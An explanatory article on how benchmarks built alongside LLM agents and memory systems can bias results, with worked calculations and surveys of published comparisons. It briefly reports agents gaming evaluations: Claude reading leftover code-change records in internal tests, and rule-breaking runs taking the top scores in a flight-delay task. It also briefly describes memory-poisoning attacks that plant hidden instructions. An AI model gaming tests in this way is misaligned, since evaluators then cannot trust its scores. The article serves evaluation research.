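# How benchmarks built alongside the systems they evaluate can bias results for LLM agents

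## What it means to build a benchmark alongside an agent

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The people who build an agent, or a component such as its memory, often also build the benchmark that tests it. The system may then score well partly because its builders designed both around the same ideas about what matters.

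*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agents to store, look up and delete memories in different databases. Its companion benchmark, PurgeBench, tests how well an agent recovers from an attack on its memory by planting 30 malicious entries in a memory store and scoring a clean-up procedure. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a procedure that does nothing or deletes everything scores 0. The best of seven procedures scored 0.64 by deleting entries according to their source, using a field that memorywire provides. Munirathinam also wrote PurgeBench, and lists "a self-evaluation on a self-built benchmark" among the paper's limitations.

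A second, similar test in the paper consists of 100 hand-written facts and 50 queries. For all 42 queries that had an answer, memorywire returned every correct fact among its top five results. Munirathinam points out that these data favour systems that combine keyword search with search by meaning, as memorywire does. On LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two memory benchmarks built by other people, memorywire scored 0.417 and 0.150. The drop from a perfect score does not measure the size of the bias, because the outside tests graded answers instead of retrieved facts, they covered only 12 and 10 questions, and the search model was deliberately weak.

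A co-designed benchmark is one whose tasks, scoring or baselines were influenced by the people, models or design ideas behind a system it evaluates. Co-design bias is the part of the system's measured advantage that comes from the resulting fit between benchmark and system, and that would not appear on the tasks the claim is about. A co-designed benchmark can have little or no co-design bias.

### Harness, compaction and memory

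A language model on its own only produces text, and the harness (or scaffold) is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap supports a claim about the models under that harness. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and the scores alone don't show whether it comes from the models or the harnesses.

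Much of the evidence on co-design concerns how a harness handles long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and an agent that reads files and runs commands soon fills it. Context compaction replaces the older history with a shorter version so that work can continue. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial for developers, Isabella He (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that reads eight long reviews about ageing in laboratory animals, about 329,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). Partway through, the harness replaced the history with a summary of about 2,800 tokens. A search of that summary for six details found all three central facts, such as the 18-day lifespan of a nematode worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables.

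The tutorial's author had labelled each of the six in advance as likely to survive or likely to be lost, and was right about all of them. The same compaction would therefore have seemed harmless to a tester who asked only for central facts and severely damaging to one who asked only for table entries.

An agent memory system stores information from earlier work and retrieves it for later steps or sessions. Suppose an agent works out from review papers that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate used in ageing research. The memory system saves that finding outside the context window, so a session next week can start from it without the agent rereading the papers.

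### Where a designer can influence the result

*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent in which the model itself decides when to compact its context and what to keep, along with a benchmark released at the same time. The team built the benchmark from coding and science exercises in existing benchmarks, and planted facts and standing instructions among them that the agent would need later. These are dependency tasks, in which a later step needs information or results from an earlier one. The team excluded collections of independent questions because every harness scores near the maximum on those and compaction cannot change the result. That reason is sound, but the choice also means that the benchmark tests what their agent was meant to be good at.

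The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites, databases or simulated customers. In some of the CTXAgent tests, the agent has to print a random code from a file, and the test software removes the file before the next turn. The code then survives only in the agent's history. If the file stayed, an agent that had forgotten the code could open it again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that current benchmarks for long tasks mostly leave progress on disk, where an agent can recover most of what compaction discards. Whether the test removes the file therefore largely determines how much a good memory improves the agent's score.

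A grader is the program, rubric or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic recommends that graders assess what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. The approaches designers do foresee are likely to be the ones their own system uses.

Someone has to configure the baselines, the systems that a new one is compared with, and their choices can affect the result. With the model Claude Opus 5.5, CTXAgent matched Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, on task success. It cost 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window and 49% less than Claude Code with its default setting. Busch and colleagues report both figures, but they could have reported only the larger one without saying anything false. Scores taken from other papers raise a similar problem. *Eywa* (2026), which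 describes another memory system, treats rivals' published results only as context because they were obtained with different models, grading prompts and retrieval limits.

Finally, the metric is the rule that turns many outcomes into one number. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Either figure can be the right one to report, depending on whether users can tolerate a failure. In the memorywire test, the perfect score measured only whether the system retrieved the right facts. On eight further queries that had no right answer, the system returned results every time.

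### Forms of dependence

The plainest case is when the same people create both the benchmark and the agent. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which a benchmark is a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. The community has not yet adopted a test that first appears in the same paper as the system, and *Eywa* includes such a caution about the test it introduces.

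A benchmark built by an agent's own developers does not always favor that agent. In the harness comparison on the CTXAgent benchmark, nearly every harness recalled nearly all of the planted facts, so recall did not distinguish them. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, CTXAgent cost 16% more than OpenAI's harness, Codex, on the mixed sessions. On the longest session, CTXAgent cost $26.29 and Codex cost $12.14.

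Commercial cases can be more complicated because one company may build the agent, a model and the benchmark. Cursor sells a coding agent that runs other companies' models and its own, Composer. It also maintains CursorBench, whose tasks come from real sessions of the company's engineers, according to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated version of an agent harness. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a marketing page, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. That description may be fair when Cursor compares two outside models, but it is much less convincing when one of the models is Composer. The research group Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

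A benchmark can also depend on the system it evaluates when its tasks exercise that system's special feature. Deleting memories by source works when the malicious entries come from an untrusted source. PurgeBench also contains entries that hide an instruction inside an otherwise legitimate, trusted memory, and every procedure failed completely on these unless it destroyed the good memories. If all 30 entries had been of that type, the winning procedure would have scored zero instead of 0.64. The benchmark's author chooses the mix of attacks, and no mix is objectively correct.

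A team may tune or train its system on the tasks that later test it. The usual protection is a holdout, a set of tasks that the developers don't see during development and use only for the final test. *Ground Truth First* (2026) redesigned a memory system after the first version failed on a set of simulated conversations, then tested the new version on the same conversations, without a holdout. It describes the resulting score of 96.8% as "partly a development-set number". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states that the evaluation data and the tested model must be independent, and that repeatedly reusing the data breaks this independence.

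A holdout from the same source gives only partial protection, since its tasks share the assumptions of the development tasks. Even a different benchmark may closely resemble those tasks. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) generated 90,000 training examples from a seed set modelled on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It then tested on several benchmarks, including the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. A stricter check uses an external benchmark, which is made by people unconnected with the system and plays no part in its development.

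Finally, the evaluated model can help make the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write passages for translation, translate them all, and grade the results. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark. When an independent program did the grading, which isolated the effect of writing the passages, Claude Opus 4 ranked on average 0.09 places higher on its own passages than on the other two models' passages. When each model also graded its own test, the gap grew to 0.55 places in a ranking of three models. The study covered translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Differences between models are large in these languages, so the figures do not carry over directly to agents.

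In agent research, the model often plays a smaller part in building the benchmark. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept only tasks that agents had solved in all three screening runs before compaction. This makes later failures easier to attribute to compaction, but it also makes the choice of tasks depend on how the agents performed in screening. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) discloses that its grader, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same company as one of the models under test and also does the internal processing for all the memory systems.

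### Leaks, cheating and grading errors

Scores can be distorted even when the benchmark and the agent were built separately. For example, a model may have seen the test answers in its training data. Benchmark makers guard against this by encrypting the tasks or adding a unique marker to them, as Reuel and colleagues recommend. These safeguards don't prevent co-design bias, which comes from the choice of tasks and persists even when the answers are secret.

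Co-design bias differs from cheating, which means getting the score without doing the work, or reporting it dishonestly. For example, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the record of code changes left over from previous attempts. Co-design bias can arise without any trick by the agent or bad faith by its builders, and Munirathinam's disclosure does not remove it.

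Grading errors are a separate problem, because anyone can recognise and repair them without knowing who built the benchmark or the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other defects and gave it a less restrictive harness. PurgeBench could be free of errors and still favour clean-up by source.

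### Internal and external validity

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms from the social sciences that help identify the problem. Internal validity concerns whether a measured difference reflects a causal effect, and external validity concerns whether the finding generalises to the case of interest.

The CTXAgent study includes an ablation, which compares a system with the same system after one component is removed. Seven models worked through identical sessions with and without the tools for managing context. Because everything else stayed the same, the comparison has internal validity, meaning that a difference in cost beyond the run-to-run noise is good evidence about the tools. External validity concerns whether the saving would also appear in a programmer's ordinary work, and the team concedes that its benchmarks "only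 partially reflect how a user actually works with an agent".

Building a benchmark alongside an agent mostly threatens external validity. The agent's advantage is real on the benchmark's tasks, but those tasks suit the agent, so the advantage may not hold on others. Co-design can also damage internal validity if the builders configure their own agent more carefully than its rivals, because the extra care then accounts for part of the performance gap.

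Testing every system under the same conditions also has a drawback. *HEAMS* (2026) evaluates memory systems through one common interface so that differences in results can be traced to particular design choices. It acknowledges that the interface cannot express some native features, and that a memory system designed together with its own harness may behave differently in that harness. A user who would run the two together might learn more from a test that also runs them together.

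### Why builders write their own tests

Papers often introduce a method and its test together, for good reasons. A new capability may have no existing test, or only tests that can't detect it, as Busch and colleagues found with independent questions. The builders also have the bug reports, which show how the agent fails in real use. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and writing tests for planned capabilities before any agent can pass them.

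People who build a benchmark alongside their own agent may also know how the product is used. Cursor's staff built CursorBench after public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. One of its tasks consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix", which an outsider would probably never think to include.

The same closeness can make a test one-sided. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its own team had to add questions that Claude should answer from what it already knew. Builders of a memory system face a similar risk because the failures they know best are the ones they built the system to fix.

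## How the bias arises, with worked calculations

A benchmark score can mislead even when every task is sound and the grader makes no mistakes. The builders decide how many tasks of each kind to include, which version of their system to report and which candidate tasks to discard. Each of these decisions can shift the result, and a short calculation can estimate by how much.

### Task mix

A team that has built a memory system will probably write many tasks that need memory. How much this distorts the result depends on how the system's advantage varies from one type of task to another. Let dₖ be the system's advantage over a rival on tasks of type k, in percentage points. Let bₖ be that type's share of the benchmark, and uₖ its share of the real use that the claim is about. The benchmark then shows an average advantage of Σ bₖdₖ (share times advantage, added up over all types), while users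 get Σ uₖdₖ. The bias is the difference:

bias = Σ (bₖ − uₖ) dₖ

In an invented example, a memory system competes with a rival on three types of task:

| Task type | Advantage (dₖ) | Share of benchmark (bₖ) | Share of real use (uₖ) | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a fact from an earlier session | +30 | 70% | 10% | +18 |
| Needs no earlier information | 0 | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| Old memories get in the way | −5 | 10% | 30% | +1 |

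The benchmark shows an advantage of 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = 20.5 points. In real use the advantage is 0.1 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−5) = 1.5 points. The 19-point difference is bias, even though the system is 30 points better on tasks that need an old fact.

If the system's advantage were the same on every type of task, the bias would be zero whatever the mix, because the task shares add up to 100% in both the benchmark and real use. When the advantage varies, the bias can be at most the share of the benchmark that would have to change type to match real use, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest advantage. In the example, this maximum is 60% × 35 = 21 points, close to the actual bias of 19.

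The system's advantage on one type of task may differ between the benchmark and real use, but the formula assumes it is the same. Suppose that the benchmark deletes files the agent will need later, as some of the CTXAgent tests do. Real users leave their files in place, and the system's advantage on their memory tasks is only 10 points instead of 30. Its overall advantage in real use is then 0.1 × 10 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, so it is slightly worse than its rival, although the benchmark still shows an advantage of 20.5 points.

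In practice, uₖ is hard to know. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) treat test datasets as a sample from some population of datasets, and ask how to characterise that population and tell whether the sample represents it. For agents, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks with the US labour market, using a language model to assign each task to an occupational category. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the team classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

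These figures show that bₖ and uₖ can be far apart, but calculating the bias also requires a particular system's advantage on each kind of work. Employment is also the wrong measure for many claims. If a company says only that its agent helps programmers, the relevant shares are how much of programmers' work each kind of task makes up.

Rankings change with the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the SuperGLUE scores of more than 55 models to rank them on every possible subset of the benchmark's eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. Many of the models were variants of one architecture with similar scores, so some of these changes in rank are probably noise. On another benchmark, for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score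 did not come first on any of the five tasks the team listed.

When a benchmark has few tasks, a single task can noticeably affect the overall result. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one task in that family.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers try many prompts, tools and settings, run each version on the benchmark and keep the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck. If a system's true success rate is p, its score on n independent tasks has a standard error (a typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points.

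Suppose, in an invented case, that a team tests 20 versions, all of which truly succeed half the time. Some will score 45% and some 55%, and the team reports the highest. For N versions with independent luck, the expected overstatement is

bias ≈ σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard error and m(N) is the expected largest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For 20 draws m is about 1.87, so the best version scores on average 5 × 1.87 = 9.3 points too high. The team would typically report about 59% for a system that succeeds 50% of the time.

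The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, from 2.8 points for two versions to 5.8 for five and 12.5 for a hundred. Adding tasks is a more effective way to reduce it. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the best of 20 versions scores only 4.7 points too high.

Versions of the same agent are rarely independent, since they mostly solve and fail the same tasks. If the luck of any two versions has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

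bias ≈ σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

The shared part of the luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so picking the highest score does not select for it. With 20 versions, a correlation of 0.5 in their luck reduces the expected overstatement from 9.3 to 6.6 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 3. Picking the best of 20 small edits to a prompt therefore overstates the score much less than picking the best of 20 quite different designs.

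In practice, versions also differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer usually gives a better version than the average one. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 versions vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise. The highest score will then be about 13 points above the average version's true success rate. On average, half of that gap is real improvement and half is luck.

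Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured a real improvement of this kind. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and scored the program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Choosing the best of three attempts on one set of flights raised this score by 0.0081 on a million other flights that no agent had seen. Before choosing, the team rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules. This mattered because picking the highest score favours whatever raises it, including mistakes and cheating. Only ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules, but those ten included the seven highest scores.

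*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this noise for agents by running each one ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings, and the standard deviations reached 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 runs of an unchanged agent would average 2.8 points above its true success rate, which is about the size of the improvements many papers announce.

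Companies have been able to select in this way on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chat models by users' votes, shortly before releasing Llama 4. The paper's team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained those places without improving its model.

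The calculation so far assumes that developers list their versions in advance. More often, each result suggests the next change, which can bias the score far more. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst trying to predict coin flips from 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the flips. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, the analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the flips in the same direction in both sets. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data. Choosing the best of 20 ready-made classifiers on a holdout of that size would have added less than one percentage point. The bias was so much larger here because the analyst made hundreds of small choices, each of which fitted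 a little of the holdout's noise.

Developers may not overfit this badly in practice. Dehghani and colleagues review studies that built new test sets for popular datasets or analysed machine-learning competitions. These studies found less overfitting than the theory allows. Agent benchmarks may be more vulnerable because many are small. Ten of the 43 that Wang and colleagues examined have fewer than 100 tasks.

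### Filtering tasks against a model

Benchmark builders often remove tasks that current models already solve, because those tasks leave no room to show progress. They run a model on a pool of candidate tasks and keep the ones it fails, which can make that model look worse than it is.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easier tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 harder ones, so its true accuracy on the pool is 50%. The benchmark's builders run the model once and keep only the tasks it fails, which are about 50 of the easier tasks and 450 of the harder ones. When the model tries these 500 tasks again, it solves about 45 of the easier ones and 45 of the harder ones, for an accuracy of 18%. A second model that also solves 50% of the pool, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's, still solves about 50% of the tasks that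 remain.

In general, let p be the model's chance of solving a given task and q the rival's, with averages p̄ and q̄ over the pool. After the filtering, the expected scores are

model: p̄ − Var(p) / (1 − p̄)

rival: q̄ − Cov(p, q) / (1 − p̄)

The variance, Var(p), measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task. The covariance, Cov(p, q), measures how much the two systems' chances vary together. In the example, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, so the model's score falls by 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32, or 32 points, to 18%. If the rival ran on the same language model and had the same strengths, the covariance would also be 0.16 and the rival's score would also fall to 18%. If the model had a 50% chance on every task, the variance would be zero and filtering would not change either system's score.

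Builders who filter against their own agent therefore put themselves at a disadvantage. If they filter against the baseline instead, they gain an advantage by the same arithmetic, and two equally good systems appear 32 points apart. Reusing the baseline's results from the filtering run biases the comparison further, because the baseline scored 0% by construction on the tasks they kept, whereas it would score 18% if run again unchanged. A developer who collects an old version's failures and then tests a new version on them can easily mistake this increase for progress.

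In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of reading and reasoning questions against each of 18 language models in turn, removing questions that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal representations. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But a model usually dropped several places in the ranking on the questions it had been used to filter, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

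The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, and some of these may have had the wrong answer recorded. The models were small text classifiers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents, but the same reasoning applies.

Builders can also keep the tasks that a model passes, as CompAct-Bench did. In the invented pool above, requiring three passes out of three would remove almost all the harder tasks and raise the model's expected accuracy from 50% to 90%. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Its team compared 15 models from those families with three others, and attributed the large gap between the groups to the general strength of the Claude and GPT models. That may be right, but it is hard to establish by comparing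 families, because a strong family could score higher either because of its strength or because its models were used to select the questions.

### Weak baselines, chosen metrics and sympathetic graders

A new system's advantage is its score minus its rival's, so a point the rival loses adds as much to the advantage as a point the new system gains. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, warn against extensively tuning a new method while leaving its competitors on their default settings.

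This adds to the bias. Using the earlier figures, suppose the builders pick the highest-scoring of 20 versions of their own system, whose true success rates vary as much as the noise in their scores, and run an average version of an equally good rival once. Their system will appear about 13 points better on average. Roughly half of that is luck, and the other half is the benefit of tuning, which the rival would also have gained if someone had tuned it. If the rival also gets 20 versions, both advantages cancel on average.

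Equal effort is hard to guarantee when the builders know their own system best. This is why neutral comparisons use testers who have no stake in any of the methods and similar experience with all of them. Weak baselines can also mislead a whole field. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier work that blamed weak baselines for a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the study of search systems.

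The choice of metric can determine which agent ranks first, even when the runs are the same. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $2 per attempt and agent B solves 55% at $1. Agent A has the higher success rate, but agent B has more successes per dollar, 0.55 to 0.30. Both metrics are reasonable, and builders who have thought about cost for months will naturally prefer the second. If they look at the results before deciding, they are also choosing the best of many possible results. Three metrics, four defensible subsets of tasks and two ways of treating crashed runs give 24 possible headline results from one set of runs. These results are strongly correlated, so the bias is smaller than it would be for 24 independent results.

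In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) found that almost any of 13 statistical methods could reach almost any rank, depending on which of 288 reasonable combinations of design and analysis choices they used. They also point out that readers of a published benchmark cannot check whether the researchers made these choices before or after seeing the results.

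A grader adds to the bias when it is more likely to accept correct work done the system's way than correct work done the rival's way. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks. The grader checks whether the agent saved its conclusion in a memory store, but the rival sometimes writes a good conclusion to a file instead. If the grader accepts 95% of the first agent's correct results and 80% of the rival's, the scores are 57% and 48%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from the grader, and adding more tasks will not remove it. A language model used as the grader can have the same effect if its instructions describe good work in the terms the system's builders use.

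### What a fresh holdout repairs

If builders used a program or a written procedure to produce their benchmark, they can easily produce a fresh holdout the same way. Testing the finished system on these new tasks removes the effect of luck in choosing among versions, but the mix of tasks stays the same.

The invented memory system described earlier has an advantage over its rival of 20.5 points on the benchmark's mix of tasks and 1.5 points in real use. Suppose its builders also test 20 equally good, independent versions on 100 benchmark tasks, but run the rival only once. Each version's score has a standard error of 5 points. The builders then keep the highest-scoring version unchanged and generate 100 new tasks.

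| Test | Expected advantage | Bias from task mix | Bias from choosing the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 29.8 | 19 | 9.3 |
| 100 new tasks from the same generator | 20.5 | 19 | 0 |
| Tasks drawn from real use | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The winner's luck on the old tasks doesn't affect scores on the new ones, so the 9.3 points disappear. But the generator still makes 70% of its tasks depend on an earlier session, and the expected advantage on those tasks is still 30 points. Generating 10,000 new tasks would narrow the margin of error around 20.5 points, which would make the result look more reliable without bringing it any closer to 1.5.

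New tasks alone do not remove the other sources of bias. If the builders pass them through the same filter, the model used for filtering is at the same disadvantage as before. The old grader will still favour the same style of answer, and a badly configured baseline will still need to be fixed.

Even the protection against luck lasts only while the holdout stays out of development. If the builders see a disappointing result, change the system and test it again on the same holdout, they are again choosing among versions. Dwork and colleagues devised an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing a holdout safely. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number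 of such cases. The proof that this prevents overfitting requires the holdout to be a random sample from the distribution of interest. If the builders' generator produced the sample, the guarantee covers only the kind of tasks that generator produces.

The flight-delay experiment includes a test of this kind. The agents tuned their programs on 100,000 flights from 2006, and the holdout was a million other flights from the same year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the programs on a million flights from 2007, and the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program. Both tests included too many flights for chance to explain the drop. The improvement measured on the 2006 holdout was real, but much of it was specific to that year. A change of year differs from a change in the mix of tasks, but a holdout from the original source cannot detect the problem in either case.

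If the builders publish results for each task type, readers can correct for the task mix by replacing the benchmark's shares with their own and recalculating. In the invented example, this gives exactly 1.5 points. The correction fails for any task type the benchmark leaves out, because nobody has measured the system's advantage there. An external benchmark may cover the missing types. Its mix may also be far from real use, but its makers did not choose that mix with this system in mind.

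## Published studies that introduce a method and its test together

Two surveys have counted how often a new method comes out ahead in the paper that proposes it, and one also checked how the same methods performed when other people compared them. Both surveys predate LLM agents and cover programs that classify or clean data, so their percentages don't apply to agents. However, researchers who propose an agent have much the same reasons to want it to come out ahead.

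### How often new methods win

In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) studied papers on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to categorise new ones. They screened the titles of 5,100 articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals of bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning, which left 59 articles on classification. Fifty-five of these compared at least two methods on real data; 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

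None of the 43 papers concluded that its new method was worse than the existing ones. Boulesteix and her co-authors sorted the conclusions into three groups of similar size. In the first, which held at most a little over a third of the papers, the new method was more accurate in general. In the second, it was about as accurate as existing methods but had another advantage, such as being faster or better in special cases. In the third, it was about as accurate and had no particular advantage. The sorting was subjective, and the researchers relied on the papers' stated conclusions without checking the figures. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

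Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, followed the same methods across papers. The methods prepare raw data from a chip that measures a chemical modification of DNA at about 450,000 sites. One paper might introduce method B and compare it with an older method, A. Another team might later introduce method C and test it against both. That team wants C to win but has no stake in whether B beats A, so Buchka and colleagues treat its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also include later studies that introduce no method.

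They found 27 relevant papers and counted the results in two ways, with ties worth half a win:

| What counts as one comparison | Newer method ranked better in the paper introducing it | Newer method ranked better in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A whole paper (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Each separate test within a paper (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

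Each row follows the same pairs of methods, so general progress in the field cannot explain the drop. Some of the improvement also seems real, because the newer methods won more of the neutral comparisons than the roughly half they would win if they were no better than the older ones.

The drop is hard to interpret. Each win counts the same regardless of its size, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the average advantage disappeared. The person who extracted the data knew which papers had introduced the methods and expected those papers' results to be optimistic. The comparisons also overlap too much for the team to calculate a margin of error.

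The neutral comparisons may be unfair in a different way. Boulesteix and colleagues had already considered taking comparisons of two methods from papers about a third, and warned that researchers focused on their own method give its competitors less attention. These researchers look for the bug when their own program does badly, but tend to accept a competitor's bad result. If this neglect hurts method B more than method A, perhaps because fewer people know how to use B, B will lose some comparisons it should have won.

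### Bias, progress and unpublished failures

Win rates can fall in this way even when every test is fair. Suppose 160 teams each develop a new method, and half are truly better than the old one and half are worse. Each team runs an unbiased comparison, but on so few datasets that the better method comes out ahead only 75% of the time. Such small tests are a realistic worry, because the median paper in the 2013 survey used five datasets. Then 60 of the 80 better methods beat the old one, and so do 20 of the 80 worse ones.

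If only new methods that win their tests are published, the new method wins in all 80 published papers. Suppose neutral researchers then repeat the 80 comparisons with tests that are just as fair and just as noisy. The 60 good methods win 45 times and the 20 bad ones win 5 times, so the new methods win 50 of the 80 repeated comparisons, or 62.5%.

The win rate in the example falls from 100% to 62.5%, close to what Buchka and colleagues found, even though nobody tuned a method to the test or neglected a competing method. Bias alone could produce the same two numbers in a field where every team publishes. The new methods would win 62.5% of neutral comparisons, and their inventors' choices of data and settings would turn the remaining losses into wins. Readers can't distinguish these two fields from a survey of published papers, because it contains only the win rates.

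In practice, the causes probably combine. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a lucky result, and the tenth keeps adjusting the method until it beats existing ones. Readers then see two papers that independently support the idea. The researchers call this story a caricature and add that real examples are hard to give because the failures stay unpublished.

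Another problem with the 2013 survey is that it looked only at the original papers. If researchers drop most of their bad ideas before writing anything, we should expect a literature full of successful methods even without bias. Isolating the effect of the test's design requires keeping the methods fixed and changing who designs the test. A later experiment did this by exchanging benchmarks between the makers of different methods.

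### Benchmarks collected for one tool

Researchers who build a method have more influence over its evaluation when they also collect the test cases. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined five collections of bugs in programs that build and train neural networks. They report that four of the five were made to evaluate an approach proposed in the same paper, and only Defects4ML came from a paper written mainly to create a benchmark.

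Three may be a better count than four, because only three of the collections accompanied tools for locating or repairing bugs. The fourth accompanied a study of the symptoms and causes of bugs. But several other collections, which the team had to exclude for reasons such as missing corrected code, also came from papers that proposed a tool.

DeepLocalize and DeepFD show how much freedom builders have in constructing a benchmark. Of the 52 bugs in DeepFD's collection, 34 come from the same forum posts and code changes as bugs in DeepLocalize's. DeepFD apparently made its own reproductions of these bugs, and its program files differ from the earlier ones. In another DeepFD case, a forum user's program for recognising handwritten digits was only 10% accurate, and correcting a likely typo raised this to 95%. The "fixed" program in the benchmark also changes the batch size and two of the network's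 mathematical functions, although the accepted forum answer mentioned neither change.

Jahangirova and colleagues analysed 305 bugs, of which only 47 used realistic data and matched their source in the faulty code, the fix and the training data. They did not test the tools that the collections were made for, so we don't know whether the changes helped those tools. A careless reproduction could just as easily make a tool look worse.

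### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if its authors describe what they ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who wrote *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), became interested in this after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't decide which score to cite.

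They scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each one documented the benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for the eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the four older, static benchmarks, such as the maths test GSM8K. AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models, and none described its software environment precisely enough to guarantee that others could reproduce it.

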